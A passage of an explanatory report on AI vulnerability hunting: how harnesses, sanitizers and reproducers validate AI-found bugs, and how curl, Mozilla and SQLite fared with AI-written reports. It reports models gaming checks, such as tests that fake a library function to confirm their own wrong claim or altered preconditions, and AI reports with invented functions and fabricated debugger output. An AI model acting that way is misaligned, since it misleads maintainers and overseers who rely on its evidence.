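Their system requires harnesses to follow each function's rules, and accepts a crash only if a harness that uses the library's public functions could reproduce it. It filed 42 reports, including five bugs from extra runs. Developers had confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected 2, with 11 still awaiting review. People also make mistakes when writing harnesses. The system flagged 53 problems in 586 harnesses already in use, and maintainers confirmed 45.

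Revelio reduces this risk by using only the harnesses that a project already has. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead reported fewer than 15 false positives in total, as quoted in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. Most occurred because the model had changed a precondition, for example by turning on a setting meant for testing.

### Tests that confirm the model's own mistake

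A model can also write a test that assumes the claim it is meant to check. Suppose the model wrongly claims that `bytearray(n)` can return `None`. Its test could replace `bytearray` with a function that returns `None`, and `first_byte(3, "fast")` would then crash at line 5 as predicted. The crash would not show that the real `bytearray` can return `None`.

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) examined agents that fix known bugs. Of the checks that seemed to support an agent's fix while it worked, 46% gave no information about the bug, because they would also have passed on the original faulty code. Running each test on both the faulty and the repaired code exposes such checks, but it doesn't catch tests that are tied to the agent's particular solution. Of the tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's fix, 27% also failed on the developers' own fix.

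An agent looking for new bugs has no repaired version of the program to compare against. A sanitizer helps because it doesn't rely on the model's prediction of the correct result, but it would not detect that the model had replaced a library function with a fake one.

### When the detector stays silent

Some bugs depend on timing. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a Firefox bug in which one part of the browser could change a piece of text while another part was reading it. A recorded run executed the relevant code without triggering an AddressSanitizer error. The researchers identified the missing coordination by comparing the code with its later fix.

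In another case, from the font library FreeType, a debugger showed the program using a position outside the valid data. AddressSanitizer reported nothing because the program had reserved more memory than it needed, and the access still fell within it. In both cases the run executed the faulty code, but the detector could not flag the fault.

A test in the default configuration will also miss a bug that needs an unusual option, but switching that option on may create a set-up that nobody uses.

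### Code that won't build, and cost

An agent can check its claims this way only if it can run the program. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code on commercial software without source code. The agents found many vulnerable functions with few false alarms, but they could not compile or run tests, and they confirmed none of 40 vulnerabilities. Revelio works only on C and C++ projects that it can build and that already have a harness.

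The cost of these trials varies a lot. Revelio found 19 new vulnerabilities in seven projects for about $300, or roughly $16 each. FuzzingBrain V2 reproduced 36 of 40 known bugs from a competition for about $1,786, but the published figures imply that it spent over half of that on the four it never reproduced. A search ends once the program crashes but can otherwise continue until the money or time runs out, so the budget partly determines which real bugs remain unconfirmed.

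### Whether an attacker can reach the path

A valid reproducer shows that a path exists in the program and configuration that ran, but not whether an attacker can supply the necessary input or would gain anything by doing so.

Even when outside input can trigger the crash, the harm may be slight. Hou and colleagues reported 16 of Revelio's confirmed null-pointer crashes as ordinary bugs because such crashes rarely have serious security consequences. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of the test cases it had sent to Mozilla were not relevant to security.

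Some of Mozilla's tests assume that an attacker has already taken over the restricted process that displays web pages, and check whether the attacker could escape it. A successful test proves that an escape path exists under that assumption. Mozilla rates many memory errors as serious without building a working attack, because it would rather fix a harmless bug than wrongly dismiss a dangerous one. It notes that a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

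*Antiproof* (2026) describes a stricter test. Its system runs the target software in a realistic configuration and sets a challenge that requires a specific capability an attacker would want. It accepts a proof only if the response solves the challenge. People can then review one test per capability instead of every report, but the result still depends on whether the configuration matches how people use the software.

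## What open-source maintainers have seen in AI vulnerability reports

The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, publish unusually detailed records of the vulnerability reports they receive. In 2025, many AI-written reports described bugs that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in October 2026 that such reports had almost disappeared since spring. The next month, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The developers found a real problem in the code in 41 of these cases but accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Fabricated reports still cause problems elsewhere. In July 2026, invented flaws in the database software SQLite reached the US government's vulnerability database, some with critical ratings.

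### curl's early AI reports

Most reports to curl were wrong even before people used AI to write them. In his blog post *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022), Stenberg counted 17 real vulnerabilities among 129 reports from the previous two years. By January 2024, he had counted 415 reports in the project's bug bounty, which paid people who found vulnerabilities. Of those reports, 64 were vulnerabilities, another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the remaining 66% were neither. But the developers could usually spot a bad report quickly.

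AI made bad reports look better, so they took longer to dismiss. In December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was detailed and well written, and it proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the overflow, then asked where it was. He closed the report that afternoon, after the user gave several more invented answers.

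In July 2025, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written submissions, and only about 5% were real vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so a false one could take up to 12 person-hours.

Obvious slop explains only part of the fall in the share of reports that describe real vulnerabilities. If 15% of reports are real and slop then grows to a fifth of the total, the share falls only to 12%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better, but he could not confirm this.

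### A path through a function that does not exist

One report from May 2025 shows how convincing the inventions could be. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), a user called evilginx claimed that a malicious server could crash curl through HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. HTTP/3 sends several streams of data over one connection. The claimed path had four steps:

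1. The server tells curl that stream 3 depends on stream 7, and that stream 7 depends on stream 3.
2. curl passes these messages to a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.
3. The function follows the circular dependency and keeps calling itself.
4. It overwrites memory, and curl crashes.

The report included code for the malicious server, debugger commands, and the contents of a processor register after the crash, `0x4141414141414141`. This value is the letter A repeated eight times in ASCII. The server was supposed to send long runs of that letter, so the value would suggest that an attacker's data had overwritten curl's memory.

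The path fails at the first step because the final HTTP/3 standard, unlike the older HTTP/2, does not let one stream depend on another. HTTP/3 priority messages give only an urgency level and a setting for sharing bandwidth, and clients send them, not servers.

The other steps seem to be invented too. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk about curl, Stenberg discussed an unnamed slop report in which the function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. He probably meant the HTTP/3 report, which fits this description. Its debugger output appears under the heading "Expected Output", so it is not presented as the record of a real run. curl closed the report as not applicable.

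This hallucinated path depends on code that does not exist. A reporter could have caught the error without running anything, by searching the source code for the function's name.

Two days after that report, Stenberg announced that everyone who reported a vulnerability would have to state whether they had used AI, and that curl would immediately ban anyone who submitted slop. "We still have not seen a single valid security report done with AI help," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025).

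### The end of the bug bounty

curl stopped paying for vulnerabilities at the end of January 2026. The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg explained that the share of reports that were real had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, and that he wanted to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies".

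AI-assisted reports had begun to improve before the payments stopped. In a weekly email, *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, Stenberg wrote that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was then preparing to publish.

After the bounty ended, reports first dropped and then rose far above their earlier level. By about May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate. In the week of *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, it received about 10 a day for several days. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports were "practically gone", although all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI. Many now came with a good reproducer, which used to be hard for reporters to write.

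Many reports are still wrong, even after the end of slop. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, an April post by Stenberg, about 15% to 16% of reports were again confirmed vulnerabilities. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) puts the average share of ordinary bugs at about 43% for the year before November. These figures cover slightly different periods, but together they imply that about two fifths of the reports described neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

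Some of these reports probably describe real behaviour that curl's developers intended. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team accepted one, classified another as an ordinary bug, and rejected three because curl's documentation already described those shortcomings. Other reports may be duplicates, since many people run the same tools on the same code.

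### Anthropic's 45 findings

The most detailed recent result comes from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects. A curl developer signed the project up in October 2026. On November 5, Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers, and rated one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Stenberg posted them publicly, and the developers reached an initial verdict on each one:

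- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong.

For the last finding, Anthropic's report recommended replacing curl's correct code with a worse version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

Hallucinated paths can therefore account for at most four of the 45 findings, and probably fewer, because a finding judged "not a bug" may still describe a path the program can take. Planned evaluations of older tools on whole projects found false positive rates of more than 80%. The rate for these 45 findings is similar, 89%, if only confirmed vulnerabilities count as correct, but it falls to 9% if ordinary bugs also count.

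The table compares this batch with curl's earlier reports. The 2026 averages are approximate and combine the two sources above.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 415 in the bounty, to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| First half of 2025 | about 5% | not published | not published |
| 2026, before November | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| 45 from OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

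The shares of vulnerabilities are not strictly comparable, because curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg said he would reject more reports about flaws that do not hurt any users or existing applications. AI models often find odd combinations of options that make curl misbehave but are unlikely to be used. In other cases, the fault occurs every time, so a programmer would notice it at once. Under the old rules, some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities, though Stenberg does not say how many.

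People disagreed about which bugs count as security vulnerabilities even before AI was involved. In March 2022, a reporter showed that a server could make curl loop forever by closing a connection in the middle of a message. The path was real, and a malicious server could easily trigger it. But a server can also keep a transfer going forever by never finishing it, so the bug seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers. Stenberg classified it as an ordinary bug, and the reporter disagreed. A reproducer could not have settled the question, because both sides agreed about what the program did.

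Even accurate reports take time to handle. Some of Anthropic's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to read a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Six vulnerabilities after two empty scans

AI tools can also miss real flaws in curl. The best-known example comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI security audits, which gives its account in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). On August 24, Stenberg wrote on social media that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity,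 and gave each a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Stenberg's own posts support the main points. Fort quotes and links to his messages about the empty scans and the 29 reports. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits Aisle with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person, and calls its findings detailed and accurate. He does not repeat the comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI.

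AISLE's summary of the result as "six to zero" is misleading, though. The other two systems had scanned curl before, and curl's developers had already fixed the flaws they found. AISLE also states that curl had used its tool since February, so its own earlier scans had probably missed these six flaws, unless the faulty code was new. When Stenberg posted the comparison, curl had accepted six of 29 reports (21%) as vulnerabilities but had not finished reviewing the rest.

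The empty scans are also weak evidence that the models wrongly rejected feasible paths. The models may never have considered those paths, or they may have found the flaws and judged them too minor to report. But the scans did not show that curl was free of vulnerabilities. The project fixed 22 more in October, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one was significant enough to bring the release forward.

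### Fabricated entries in the US database

In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability advisories, many of them about SQLite. Berger (2026) analyzed them for the security company JFrog in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* and concluded that 54 were completely fabricated. The other contained a real bug.

Berger examined six of the SQLite entries closely. One placed a flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines. Another blamed a function that SQLite's developers added only after the version in question. A third contains a clear hallucinated path. It claimed that SQLite frees the list that holds a query's sorting order and later reads the list's length from the freed memory. Here is the real code, with new comments:

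```c
sqlite3ExprListDelete(db, pPrior->pOrderBy);  // frees the list
pPrior->pOrderBy = 0;                         // clears the pointer
```

The second line immediately clears the pointer, so SQLite cannot use it to read the freed list. Berger also built the affected versions and ran the six supposed reproducers with AddressSanitizer, which reported no errors. Three ran normally, and the other three failed because their input was malformed.

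These entries got through because nobody had to reproduce the bugs. MITRE, the US non-profit that helps run the CVE catalogue, accepts submissions through a public form and does not verify who sent them. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE relies on people to have checked their own claims. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, then imports the entries. According to Berger, NIST's experts used to analyse each one but largely stopped in February 2024 because there were too many. Three of the six entries Berger examined had critical scores, the highest 9.8 out of 10.

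SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp, learned of the entries from outside analysts. Hipp (2026) wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the project. MITRE rejected the entries on July 31, the day after JFrog published its analysis. curl is less exposed to this problem because it assigns its own CVE numbers. Hipp looked into gaining that right for SQLite but decided it involved too much paperwork.

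According to Hipp, the Linux company SUSE ran many of the entries through Claude, which also classified them as fabricated. It is less certain that a language model wrote the advisories. Berger relied partly on GPTZero, an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. The invented functions and line numbers look like a model's errors, but someone may have made up the flaws on purpose. The case shows how easily a plausible false path can enter an official database, but not how often a model invents one when someone uses it to look for real bugs.

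### Why curl's reports improved

Within a few months, models improved, curl ended its bounty, and reporters began to attach working reproducers. Because these changes overlapped, curl's record cannot show how much each contributed.

Bounty payments were probably part of the problem, but they cannot fully explain it. HackerOne, which ran curl's bounty, compared curl with other open-source projects that also paid for vulnerabilities, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Reports to curl rose sharply over the year before the bounty ended, while reports to the others stayed flat or fell slightly. Reports to curl dropped after the payments stopped, but curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which may have caused some of the drop. In March, curl returned to HackerOne without the payments, and reports reached a record number. These later reports were also much better, which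 suggests that the tools had improved.

A model could hallucinate execution paths as often as before while curl received far fewer reports of them. A reporter who runs a reproducer can discover that a suspected path is impossible and decide not to send a report, and nobody counts unsent reports.

curl is also an unusual project. Its developers and outside auditors have examined the code for decades, so few easy vulnerabilities remain, and this lowers the precision of any tool. Suppose a scanner raises 10 false alarms on each of two projects. If it finds 90 real flaws in the first, its precision there is 90%. If it finds only 10 in the second, its precision is 50%, even though it made the same number of mistakes.

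### Firefox and Linux

Few other projects publish comparable figures. As mentioned earlier, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs and had fewer than 15 false positives. If both figures cover the same work, at most about 5% of its system's findings were false. But Mozilla ran the scans itself and confirmed bugs with tests before counting them, so this rate is a poor guide to the quality of reports from strangers.

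The only comment about Linux is a brief one from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable releases. He replied to Stenberg's post about AISLE that he was "seeing the same for Linux as well". Fort quotes the reply, which gives no numbers.

In his October talk, Stenberg listed 28 projects, including Firefox, Linux and Django, in a section on the overload of security reports. The list also includes Ruby, which did not have a surge like curl's in 2025, so the 2026 wave seems to have reached projects that largely escaped the earlier slop. Stenberg did not say in the talk what share of the reports to those projects were correct.
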